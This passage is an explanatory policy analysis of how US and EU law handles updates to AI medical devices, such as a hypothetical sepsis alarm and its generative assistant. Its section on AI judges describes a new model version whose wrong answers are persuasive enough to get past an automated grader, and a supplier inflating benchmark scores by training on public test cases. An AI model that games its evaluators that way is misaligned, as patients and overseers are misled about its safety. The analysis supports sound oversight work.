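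As written, the threshold for reporting a death is low. The definitions in *Medical Device Reporting* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) cover any death in which a device "was or may have been a factor", including through inadequate design. A death from sepsis after the alarm did not sound could meet that test.

In practice, nobody on the ward may connect the death with the software. A missed case produces no alert, whereas a false alarm brings a nurse to the bedside. Sepsis also kills many patients whose doctors recognize it promptly, so the death looks like an ordinary clinical failure. Staff who know that the alarm misses one case in five will not find another miss unusual. The rules also do not require a report if a medically qualified person would reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the death.

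Even full reporting would not clearly show a drop in the alarm's sensitivity. If one in six missed patients died and hospitals reported every such death, the 40 hospitals would file 400 reports a year at 80% sensitivity and 600 at 70%. But individual reports do not show how many patients the alarm assessed, so the rise could also mean that more hospitals had bought it. The reports would also need to identify the version, because different models may have monitored a patient who died in March and one who died in May.

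The malfunction rule comes closer to covering drift. A malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications, which include every claim in the device's labelling. If the label gives a sensitivity of 80%, a single missed case is not a malfunction, because that figure implies 20 misses in every 100 cases. A fall to 70% over thousands of cases is arguably a malfunction. The maker could reply that the labelled figure is the result of one study, not a guarantee for every later patient. This reply is weaker if the maker follows the FDA's advice to state current performance in the labelling after each planned update.

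For an ordinary report, the 30 days start when any of the maker's employees becomes aware of a reportable event. The five-day deadline starts when managers learn that an event needs urgent action, and the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations mention trend analysis as one way they can learn this. However, part 803 does not require a maker to look for trends, so a maker that calculates sensitivity every month may have to report a decline that a less careful competitor never discovers. The careful maker may still hesitate to report it, because successful treatment can lower measured sensitivity by almost as much when the model has not changed.

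The reporting form is also poorly suited to a gradual decline in performance, because it is meant for individual events. Since 2018, the FDA has let eligible manufacturers summarize reports every quarter instead, which would suit such a decline better.

### When an update counts as a correction

Part 806 applies once the maker corrects or removes a device. A correction includes modifying or adjusting a device where it is in use, which covers a software update. eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* requires the maker's report to list any related injuries, the number of devices involved and every customer that received one. According to eCFR's *General Provisions*, a maker need not report a change that improves performance but neither reduces a risk to health posed by the device nor remedies a violation of the law. The maker must keep a record of the correction whether or not it has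 to report it.

Here is how the rule would probably apply to five updates of the sepsis alarm:

| Update | Report needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining restores sensitivity from 70% to 80% | Yes | The alarm was missing patients that its labelling led hospitals to expect it would find. |
| The maker returns to version 7 because version 8 misses sepsis after surgery | Yes | The purpose is to reduce a risk to health. |
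| Retraining cuts false alarms, with sensitivity still at 80% | Usually not | It improves performance, unless the false alarms were themselves putting patients at risk. |
| Retraining raises sensitivity from 80% to 84% | Unclear | It helps patients, but the old version worked as labelled. |
| The maker recalibrates the risk scores every quarter | Unclear | The rule exempts routine servicing, which includes calibration. |

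The argument against reporting the rise to 84% is that the extra patients were at risk from the infection, not the alarm. FDA guidance from 2014 supports this argument because it treats a change that improves a device as an enhancement rather than a recall, provided the device did not violate the law.

The argument that recalibrating a model is exempt maintenance is weaker. The exemption covers regularly scheduled maintenance, but not unexpected repairs or identical repairs to multiple units. Unlike recalibrating an instrument, which returns it to a known standard, recalibrating a risk model changes the advice that doctors see. A quarterly schedule helps the maker's case, but correcting the same fault at 40 hospitals looks much more like making identical repairs to multiple units.

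Part 806 does not exempt updates made under a PCCP. An update that repairs a dangerous loss of sensitivity can therefore require a report even when it falls within the plan and needs no new marketing submission.

Calling an update a correction can also embarrass the maker, because the FDA may classify it as a recall. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes recalls as voluntary, although the agency can order one when a device would probably cause serious harm or death. A company that reported every retraining could appear to be recalling its product four times a year, which gives it a reason to describe each update as an improvement.

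If the maker hasn't noticed the fall to 70%, it won't know there is a problem to correct. The next scheduled retraining might fix the problem by chance, and the maker would record the change as an ordinary performance improvement.

### Ordered studies and approval conditions

Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a study of a Class II or III device whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. A sepsis alarm would probably qualify. The FDA needs a reason to order the study, and it may have none if nobody has reported a problem. The maker then has up to 15 months to begin, by which time five quarterly updates could have replaced the version that prompted the order.

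The FDA can also make continued evaluation and regular reports a condition of premarket approval. This would be a natural way to require monitoring from the first day, but nearly all AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) instead. For Class II devices, the FDA can include postmarket surveillance in the "special controls" for a type of product. It would have to write such a control for sepsis software in general, and it might not suit a model that changes every quarter.

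### The quality system

The Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2, 2026, imposes the only general duties that apply continuously, without an incident or order to trigger them. It incorporates ISO 13485, which requires makers to collect feedback after sale, use it in managing risk, analyse data for trends, and correct the causes of problems. FDA inspectors can now read a company's internal audits and management reviews, which the old rules largely exempted from routine inspection.

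The standard lets the maker choose the data and methods. One company could compare the sepsis alarm's scores with final diagnoses every month, while another could count complaints. Complaints are a poor measure of missed cases because staff complain about the false alarms that interrupt them.

The FDA treats as a complaint any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in a device's performance. If a nurse emails the maker that a device's alarm seems to miss patients after surgery, the maker has to evaluate the message and decide whether it describes a reportable event. An inspector can later check how the maker handled it.

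A PCCP can create a much more specific duty, such as the monthly sensitivity check in the sepsis alarm's plan. If the recorded outcomes were accurate, data from all 40 hospitals would quickly reveal a fall in sensitivity to 70%, which is below the plan's limit for restoring the previous version. Restoring version 7 would help if version 8 was faulty, but not if drift had reduced the sensitivity of both. Most makers of AI devices have no PCCP and so have made no such commitment.

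### Evidence from reports and recalls

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, most about malfunctions. Its public database, MAUDE, contains few about AI devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched reports with 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943 reports, nearly all about fewer than five products. Many reports also lacked basic information. The database therefore provides almost no information about the safety of most AI devices. Babic and colleagues argue that a system built around individual adverse events is a poor way to find drift or weak performance in particular groups of patients.

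In an earlier study, *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) classified 266 events involving machine-learning devices by reading the reports that makers and others submitted between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, and 16% of the events involved actual harm. Mistakes in how people used a device made up only 7% of events, but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device. The share of data problems may be high partly because users can easily spot a blurred scan or a missing input, but not a plausible risk score that is slightly too low.

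Recalls show that makers do find serious faults, often early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 950 authorized devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

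The last figure does not prove that large companies make worse products, since their devices may be in more hospitals and they may have more staff to investigate complaints. The early timing suggests that many faults were present at launch, and better testing might have caught some of them. Little of that testing measures what happens to patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 authorized AI devices, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death or readmission. None of these figures shows how often devices decline later, because a decline must be measured before it can lead to a recall.

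Rost (2026) takes a more favourable view in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rating the FDA's accountability system for AI devices as "strong". Rost cites public summaries, the MAUDE database, and the agency's powers over recalls, labelling and marketing authorization. Few other AI regulators have comparable powers. But the rating is one analyst's judgement, and MAUDE is weak evidence of accountability if so few useful reports reach it.

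### ECRI's survey and reporting network

ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, asked hospitals in August 2026 to report AI errors to its own network. It surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, and 31% said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Thirty-four percent had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

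The survey cannot show how often AI makes mistakes, because it counted people rather than errors and relied on respondents' own judgement. The tools respondents encountered most were ambient scribes, which draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients and generally fall outside FDA device rules. The most useful finding may be that 35% were unsure whether they had seen an AI error. If many of the people responsible for safety cannot tell, reporting rules that depend on hospital staff will miss many errors.

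ECRI has run its Problem Reporting Network since 1972. Anyone in healthcare can report a problem confidentially and for free, including an error that staff caught before it reached a patient. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate, tell the person what they found, and issue hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when they identify a risk. The network fills part of the gap left by the FDA's rules, which do not require hospitals to report malfunctions. But it depends on somebody noticing the error, and reporting to ECRI does not replace a mandatory report to the FDA.

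### Draft guidance and the request for comment

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would move some of this work to the marketing submission. The draft covers an AI device from design to use and encourages makers to submit a plan for monitoring its performance after sale. Solaiman (2025) notes in *From Bench to Bedside* that such plans are meant to detect data drift. The plan should explain how the maker will collect and analyse data, look for the causes of a decline in performance, release corrections, and tell users about the results.

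A useful plan for the sepsis alarm would name the hospitals that supply outcome data, the clinicians who review missed cases, and the result that triggers an investigation. It could also commit the maker to separate checks for surgical patients. The draft leaves these details to the maker. It is not binding, and even a final version would mainly affect new submissions, so an alarm already in use could continue without a plan.

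The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made finishing it one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the same fiscal year. It invited comments on these priorities until November 30.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA separately asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which metrics and data sources organizations rely on, what results make them act, how user behaviour affects performance, and what practical obstacles they face in monitoring. The request proposed no new duties. Comments closed on December 1, and ECRI was among the organizations that replied. The agency is also working with the University of Maryland on methods for assessing AI devices before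 and after deployment, according to the university's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

The FDA has since paid for a more direct test of monitoring. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the contract at a conference on November 18. He said that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build the system, but did not name any or give the contract's value or timetable.

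According to Yesil, ECRI will recruit hospitals to a Clinical AI Advisory Group until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish its findings in evaluation reports and on public dashboards. The schedule suggests slower monitoring than the "real time" monitoring Yesil describes. If the last hospitals join in March 2027 and then collect a year of new data, the full results will not be available before the spring of 2028. Hospitals that already hold suitable records could supply them sooner.

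The project creates infrastructure but no new enforcement powers, so ECRI cannot make a hospital take part or order a maker to withdraw an alarm. If ECRI finds a dangerous decline, the maker's reporting duties may apply, and the FDA can use its existing powers. In the meantime, each hospital must decide who may switch a device off. Health Data Management recommends settling in advance who can override the device immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who decides that it is safe to use again.

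What ECRI can learn about updates under the contract will depend on whether it records each device's version. A hospital with 300 sepsis cases a year can detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to about 74% if the alarm doesn't change during the year. If there is a new version every quarter, the hospital has too few cases per version to detect even a fall to 70%. ECRI could solve this by combining data from several hospitals, but only if it knows which version each one was using.

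## Generative models and updates made by outside suppliers

Suppose the maker of the sepsis alarm adds an assistant that reads the patient's chart, explains each alarm in a few sentences and suggests what to do next. The maker rents the assistant's base model from an AI company. Checking the alarm is fairly simple, because the maker can compare each score with a diagnosis. The assistant is harder to check, because it writes free text that can differ every time and the AI company can change the model without asking the maker.

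### What generative models add to the problem

Makers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs. The FDA warned in a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, that for generative devices the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Even 20 yes-or-no findings can combine in about a million ways, and a doctor can word the notes on each combination in many ways.

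Generative models also usually choose each word partly at random, so the same chart can produce good advice one time and bad advice the next. A consistent assistant might always give wrong advice on the same 5% of charts, while an erratic one might have a 5% chance of giving wrong advice on any chart. If the maker tests each chart once, both will fail on about 5% of charts, and the maker can't tell which kind of assistant it has. If the maker runs each chart ten times, the consistent assistant will still fail on 5% of charts, but the erratic one will fail at least once on about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The maker can look for what the consistent assistant's bad charts have in common, but the erratic one's failures may have no pattern.

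This variation makes versions harder to compare. Balachandran's method can certify an update without labels if the old and new versions disagree about at most 0.5% of patients. Two runs of the erratic assistant, with no update between them, would produce one right and one wrong result on 9.5% of charts (2 × 0.95 × 0.05).

Updates from outside suppliers create a legal problem as well as a technical one. According to an FDA advisory committee document, the base models in generative AI products may not themselves be medical devices, and their developers intend them to change rapidly. When a supplier changes its model, the device maker has duties under device law even though it did not choose the change, and the supplier may have none.

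### Whether any authorized device uses generative AI

After the discussion paper came out, an HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software authorized, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc on December 23, 2025 (510(k) number K253281). Innolitics describes the product as a narrow function that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the clinical content.

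Both accounts could be right if the FDA does not count a product as generative when fixed rules make its clinical decisions. On either account, the agency has not cleared a language model to act as an independent doctor.

Fixed rules limit the harm that an update to the language model can do, but they do not eliminate it. If a new version recorded a patient's dose as 50 units instead of 15, the rules would still run as designed, but they would use the wrong dose.

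MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given a handful of other generative products breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not authorization. They include tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports, made by Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. The agency describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that the paper's ideas for testing before sale fit existing law, but that its ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take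 months or years, as it did after the FDA's 2019 paper on adaptive AI.

The paper rates each function on two axes. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information, through directing someone to act and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives these examples from the paper:

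| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

The sepsis assistant directs doctors to act, and a wrong suggestion could be fatal, so it would rank high on the consequences axis. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make its advice less directive. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions.

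Covington points out that the paper does not explain how much evidence each position on the grid requires, or how the grid relates to device Classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raises similar objections in its letter to the agency, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes but wants objective criteria, worked examples, and no sudden jump in requirements when a device moves slightly on the grid.

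The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. The Chamber is right that a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment is safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. But the FDA is cautious because patients often cannot check the output, and that concern applies whenever they act on it before a clinician has seen it.

The paper suggests two stages of testing before sale. In benchmarking, the maker runs the finished device, not just the base model, through large sets of test cases. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its purpose when users try to push it outside, indicates when it is uncertain, calculates doses correctly and gives similar answers when a user rephrases a question. Sending every user to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

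Clinical confirmation then tests the device in more realistic conditions. The options are tests on past patient records, "shadow" use (the software runs on live patients but staff do not see its output), conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

Lenz observes that these stages largely rename the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz sees a more basic problem in the paper's failure to explain how to specify what a device with varying outputs should do. Without that specification, a maker has no sound way to set a pass mark.

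### Licensing AI like a clinician

The FDA calls this approach competency-based because it resembles how doctors qualify, through exams, supervised practice and later reassessment. According to Innolitics, the paper cites a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026. The argument for such schemes is that medical schools don't test students on every case they might meet as doctors, so regulators need not test a device on every possible input.

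The comparison with doctors has limits. Exams are useful for assessing doctors partly because people who can make a difficult diagnosis can usually make an easy one, which may not be true of a language model. A doctor's knowledge also changes slowly, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight, and a recurring error in a model affects every hospital that uses it. If a licence covered only the version that passed the exam, every update would need a new licence. Automated tests would make it feasible to repeat the benchmarking each time, but not the months of supervised practice.

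A licence for AI could also confuse the roles of regulators, because US states license doctors while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability, and prefers to test a device on the specific tasks it is for. This position is sound for a narrow product, and the FDA's ten areas could accommodate it, but it is less helpful for an assistant that answers whatever a user asks.

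The paper also considers comparing devices with a "median clinician in practice". An assistant that matches the median could be a large improvement for a hospital with no specialist on duty at night, but it could worsen care at a hospital with excellent specialists if they start to defer to it.

### When the supplier changes the model

The discussion paper asks how makers should detect and respond to changes in a supplier's model. One way, which Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024, is to rerun the same stored cases every night. Suppose the assistant normally gives wrong advice on about 20 of 1,000 stored cases, and the maker investigates if it finds 36 or more errors. If errors vary independently between runs, chance alone would trigger an investigation only once every three or four years. If a new release of the base model doubled the error rate to 4%, the maker would have about a three-in-four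 chance of detecting the change on the first night.

That is much faster than waiting for patients' diagnoses. But stored cases cannot reveal drift, because the patients in them never change. A supplier may also train its next model on public test cases, knowingly or not, which would raise the assistant's score without improving its advice. A maker therefore needs private cases to check the supplier's changes and data from current patients to check for drift. At an FDA advisory committee meeting, Dr. Dreyer similarly recommended checking the device's current performance separately from any change in the underlying model.

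A maker that detects a harmful change must be able to undo it. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate advance notice of changes and "version pinning", in which the supplier keeps a particular version available. A pinned version behaves much more like a locked model, although its output can still vary between runs. Pinning only postpones the problem if the supplier later retires the version. If the supplier gave 90 days' notice and the replacement needed a new 510(k), a review lasting 151 days, the 2024 median, would leave the maker without an authorized version for about two months. The maker could avoid this by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters developers can download, but it would have to maintain that model itself.

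The FDA suggests that after a change, a maker could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the results with those from before authorization. A PCCP could set out these tests in advance. The plan would work best if the maker can name the replacement model and describe how it differs from the current one. A plan that covered "any future release of the base model" would probably be too vague.

The paper also proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file, with permission, in their submissions. According to Innolitics, the suggested contents include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups and the developer's commitments to announce updates. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech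 Dive compared the file to the confidential one that lets a gel capsule manufacturer tell the FDA how it makes its capsules without telling its competitors.

The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It could spare 20 makers from sending the same questions to one supplier. However, the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A company that earns little from medical devices may see mainly extra work and legal risk. The file would also need a new entry for each release, and a maker that cannot read the confidential parts would still have to test how each release affects its product.

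### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it closely after sale. The maker would periodically repeat the benchmarks, watch for drift and have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs.

Innolitics has campaigned since 2024 for less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It would benefit from this trade, but its argument is serious. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and the cost can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring shows how the device works in ordinary use and continues after each update. If a device depends on an outside supplier, the supplier may replace the tested version before any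 hospital uses the device.

The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the maker collects the missing evidence. Suppose a study of 300 patients finds no dangerous advice from the sepsis assistant. If the assistant actually gave dangerous advice for 0.5% of patients, a study of that size would still have a 22% chance of finding none (0.995^300). With 600 patients, that chance would fall to 5%.

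Suppose the FDA accepts the smaller study, and 40 hospitals with a combined 400,000 admissions a year use the assistant once per admission. At a rate of 0.5%, it would give dangerous advice 2,000 times a year. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1% of outputs would see 11 a day and find the first dangerous one after about 18 days on average. By then the assistant would have given dangerous advice about roughly 100 patients. Staff would ignore some of it, but the number of patients would be higher if reviewers missed an error or the maker didn't act at once. Reviewing 10% of outputs would cut the number to about ten patients but take ten times the work.

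In practice, monitoring is weaker than this. Few useful reports on AI devices reach the FDA's database, and recalls are usually voluntary. Lenz adds that the quality rules require a maker to re-verify a released device when its design changes, but that a generative device's performance can drift without a distinct design change. Before the paper appeared, even the industry group CTA, which opposes burdensome mandates, acknowledged that few established protocols covered who should monitor these tools and how.

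The FDA has offered a similar trade before. Its guidance on high-risk and novel devices allows companies to answer some remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after sale, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. Its TEMPO pilot now goes further by letting companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, according to MedTech Dive. The pilot could provide direct evidence on the trade if the FDA publishes how quickly companies detected problems and what they did about them.

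The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, which describes competing views. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. In its letter, the Chamber asks for monitoring proportionate to risk and for examples of when shadow use would give the FDA enough reliable evidence.

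Provider groups argue that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association similarly asked the FDA for risk-based standards for vendors after deployment. Dreyer suggested to the advisory committee that the FDA consider duties for the organizations that deploy generative AI as well.

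Both sides have a point, since the maker knows which version is running and the hospital knows what happened to the patient. The maker should pay for the monitoring and analyse the results, because it profits from the device and can compare hospitals. It still needs hospitals to report patient outcomes, and under the trade, a hospital that didn't would be using a device backed by less evidence without helping to collect more.

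Researchers and patient advocates have welcomed more monitoring, but this does not mean they accept weaker evidence before sale. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current monitoring standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, called for more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

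Industry and clinicians had already disagreed about the FDA's powers in an earlier debate. In *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the device industry group AdvaMed argues that the agency's existing tools are sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants it to update its routes to market. If AdvaMed is right, the FDA could start making the trade without waiting for Congress. But the trade relies on monitoring, so the FDA would need a reliable way to end an authorization when the monitoring fails, and new powers would matter most for that purpose.

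In 2025 the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposed targeted surveillance of medical AI. Concentrating on the riskiest devices would make monitoring more affordable. But with generative devices, people may not know in advance which questions will produce dangerous answers, so targeted checks would also need a random sample to find unexpected failures.

Shadow use offers a better trade-off for many devices. In one week, the 40 hospitals would produce about 7,700 outputs hidden from treating doctors, and clinicians could grade 600 of them before the assistant influenced anyone's care. This would not show how staff respond to the assistant's advice, so monitoring would still have to resolve some uncertainty. The FDA could reasonably accept that uncertainty when a clinician checks each output, errors do limited harm and the maker has agreed in advance to suspend the device after a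 set number of errors. The case for accepting it is much weaker for software that adjusts a patient's insulin at home, because the first sign of an error may be an injury.

### When an AI model judges the updates

Human grading is the main bottleneck in this testing. At five minutes per answer, clinicians would need 83 hours to grade the 1,000 answers in the nightly test. Makers therefore want to use another AI model to grade the answers. Innolitics suggests that experts could grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and use them to train a model that grades the rest. The FDA's paper leaves this option open. It says human graders should be independent of the device maker and the model developer, and that the same expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

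An AI judge becomes less reliable when the maker uses it both to choose an update and to prove that the update is better. The candidate with the judge's highest score could be the one that gives the best advice, or the one whose mistakes the judge is worst at noticing. Here is an invented example in which the judge never marks a correct answer as wrong:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
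| Answers that are wrong | 4% | 5% |
| Wrong answers the judge catches | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong answers the judge misses | 1% | 3% |
| Agreement between judge and clinicians | 99% | 97% |

The new version gives more wrong answers but writes them more persuasively, so the error rate measured by the judge falls from 3% to 2% and the maker releases a worse product. Fresh test cases would fix the bias from reusing records but not this problem, because the judge would make the same mistakes on new patients.

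Checking the judge's overall agreement with people may not help either. Innolitics proposed that engineers and radiologists audit an AI judge against acceptance rates above 95%. If that meant agreement on 95% of answers, the judge in this example would pass the audit on both versions. The audit needs to check whether the judge misses more errors in one version than in the other.

A second AI model from another company may catch some of these errors, but it may also miss the same ones as the first judge if both learned from similar text. At an FDA advisory committee meeting, the agency's Dr. Badano said that model-based evaluation needs careful oversight to avoid problems such as leakage between models. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) notes that human experts can notice subtle clinical cues that automated scores miss.

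A practical compromise is to let the AI judge choose among candidates but have clinicians grade a random sample of answers from both the chosen version and the current one, without knowing which version produced each answer. In 1,000 answers from each version, the clinicians would expect to find 10 errors that the judge missed in the current version and 30 in the chosen one. Adding these to the errors the judge caught gives true error rates of 4% for the current version and 5% for the chosen one.

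The judge may also run on a supplier's model. If the supplier changes that model, the assistant's score can rise or fall even when its advice stays the same. The maker should therefore keep a set of answers that clinicians have already graded and run the judge on them before every comparison.

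## European device law and the AI Act

To sell the sepsis alarm in the EU, its maker pays a private notified body to check the product and the company against the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It does not need a public agency's permission. From August 2028, the same assessment must also cover the AI Act. Unlike the MDR, the AI Act has a rule for updates that a maker plans in advance, so the legal position of quarterly retraining depends on how the two laws interact.

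### Device class and the notified body

Under the MDR's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alarm is probably in Class IIb, although a literal reading of the rule would put it in Class III. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision, and software that guides care in a critical situation without making the diagnosis itself is in Class IIb.

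A device's class determines how closely the notified body examines it. The notified body reviews the technical documentation of every Class III device, but for most Class IIb devices it has to review the documentation of only one representative of each group of similar products before issuing a certificate. The MDCG (2025), a group of national device authorities, confirmed in joint guidance with the EU's AI Board that the same sampling will apply under the AI Act. If a maker sells similar alarms for sepsis and kidney failure, the notified body might review only the kidney alarm's file at first. The guidance does not address whether an update plan in the unreviewed sepsis file would count as assessed.

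Notified bodies also audit each company at least once a year. Their certificates last for up to five years.

### Which changes need approval

Section 4.10 of the MDR's Annex IX requires the notified body's approval for changes that could affect an approved device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. Unlike the FDA's 510(k) rule, it is not limited to significant effects. Read literally, it therefore requires approval for every quarterly version. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

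The rule is looser for Class IIb devices that the notified body only samples. Their makers must report plans for substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices. Each maker's contract with the notified body sets much of the detail, so two makers could have different duties for the same kind of retraining.

Under 2020 guidance on devices certified under the EU's older rules, changing an algorithm is a significant design change, but correcting a software error is not. Retraining does not fit clearly into either category because it changes the parameters but not the method of calculation.

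Approval can also be slow. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 count in which only seven of 35 notified bodies offered audits within a year. A maker that needed a new audit for each version could not have released updates quarterly then, though capacity may have changed since.

### Planned changes under Article 43(4)

The AI Act treats a medical AI system as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, which generally means Class IIa and above. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications as long as the maker predetermined them at the initial assessment and documented them.

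This exception may not cover the sepsis alarm. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but the alarm's maker retrains it by hand and releases locked versions. The Act's general definition probably leads to the same result, though. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial only if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Planned manual retraining would therefore not count, and neither would unplanned retraining that left the alarm compliant and its purpose unchanged.

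McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), who interviewed a device regulator's software specialist and a manufacturer's team for *Responsibility and Regulation*, saw a contradiction in the 2021 draft of the AI Act. Small changes within a device's intended use could add up until the device no longer complied, even though the law did not class them as modifications. The final text partly answers this objection because the maker must determine both the changes and the system's performance in advance. If the plan set a minimum sensitivity of 77%, a version with 74% would fall outside it, though the maker would still have to measure sensitivity correctly to know this.

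The rule resembles a US PCCP, but the two differ in several ways:

| | FDA PCCP | AI Act, Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The FDA | A notified body chosen and paid by the maker |
| Time of review | With a marketing submission | At the initial conformity assessment |
| Required detail | FDA guidance recommends specific changes, test methods, pass marks and an impact assessment | Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes, the performance and the technical measures that keep the system compliant |
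| Information for users | Labelling mentions the plan but should not describe unreleased changes | Instructions for use must describe the planned changes |
| Basis in device law | Section 515C of the device statute | None in the MDR, only non-binding guidance |

The FDA's version is more predictable because one agency reviews every plan and has published examples. The EU has dozens of notified bodies, which may disagree about whether "retraining on newer records" is specific enough. But notified bodies may find it easier to get expertise. McGarry and colleagues point out that a regulator that certifies devices itself has to compete for AI specialists, while a system that delegates certification can more easily bring them in from outside.

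The MDCG advises that a planned change under Article 43(4) of the AI Act should not count as a change to the certified device under section 4.10 of the MDR's Annex IX. One plan would then satisfy both laws. The maker would have to specify the changes clearly, describe the expected performance and explain how it will validate each change. Future EU guidance will probably build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum.

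This reading is sensible, but the MDR contains no such exception, and only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the two laws' assessment requirements apply to devices that keep learning. A cautious maker would ask its notified body to confirm in writing that the plan covers both.

Article 43(4) is also harder to apply to the sepsis assistant, which depends on a supplier's language model. Afdideh and colleagues note that the AI Act attaches consequences to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) but does not define it technically. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use a threshold of one-third of the original training computation. Critics cited by Afdideh and colleagues object that some techniques substantially change a model's behaviour with almost no computation. The maker should therefore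 judge a change to the assistant by its effect on the advice rather than by the computation it required.

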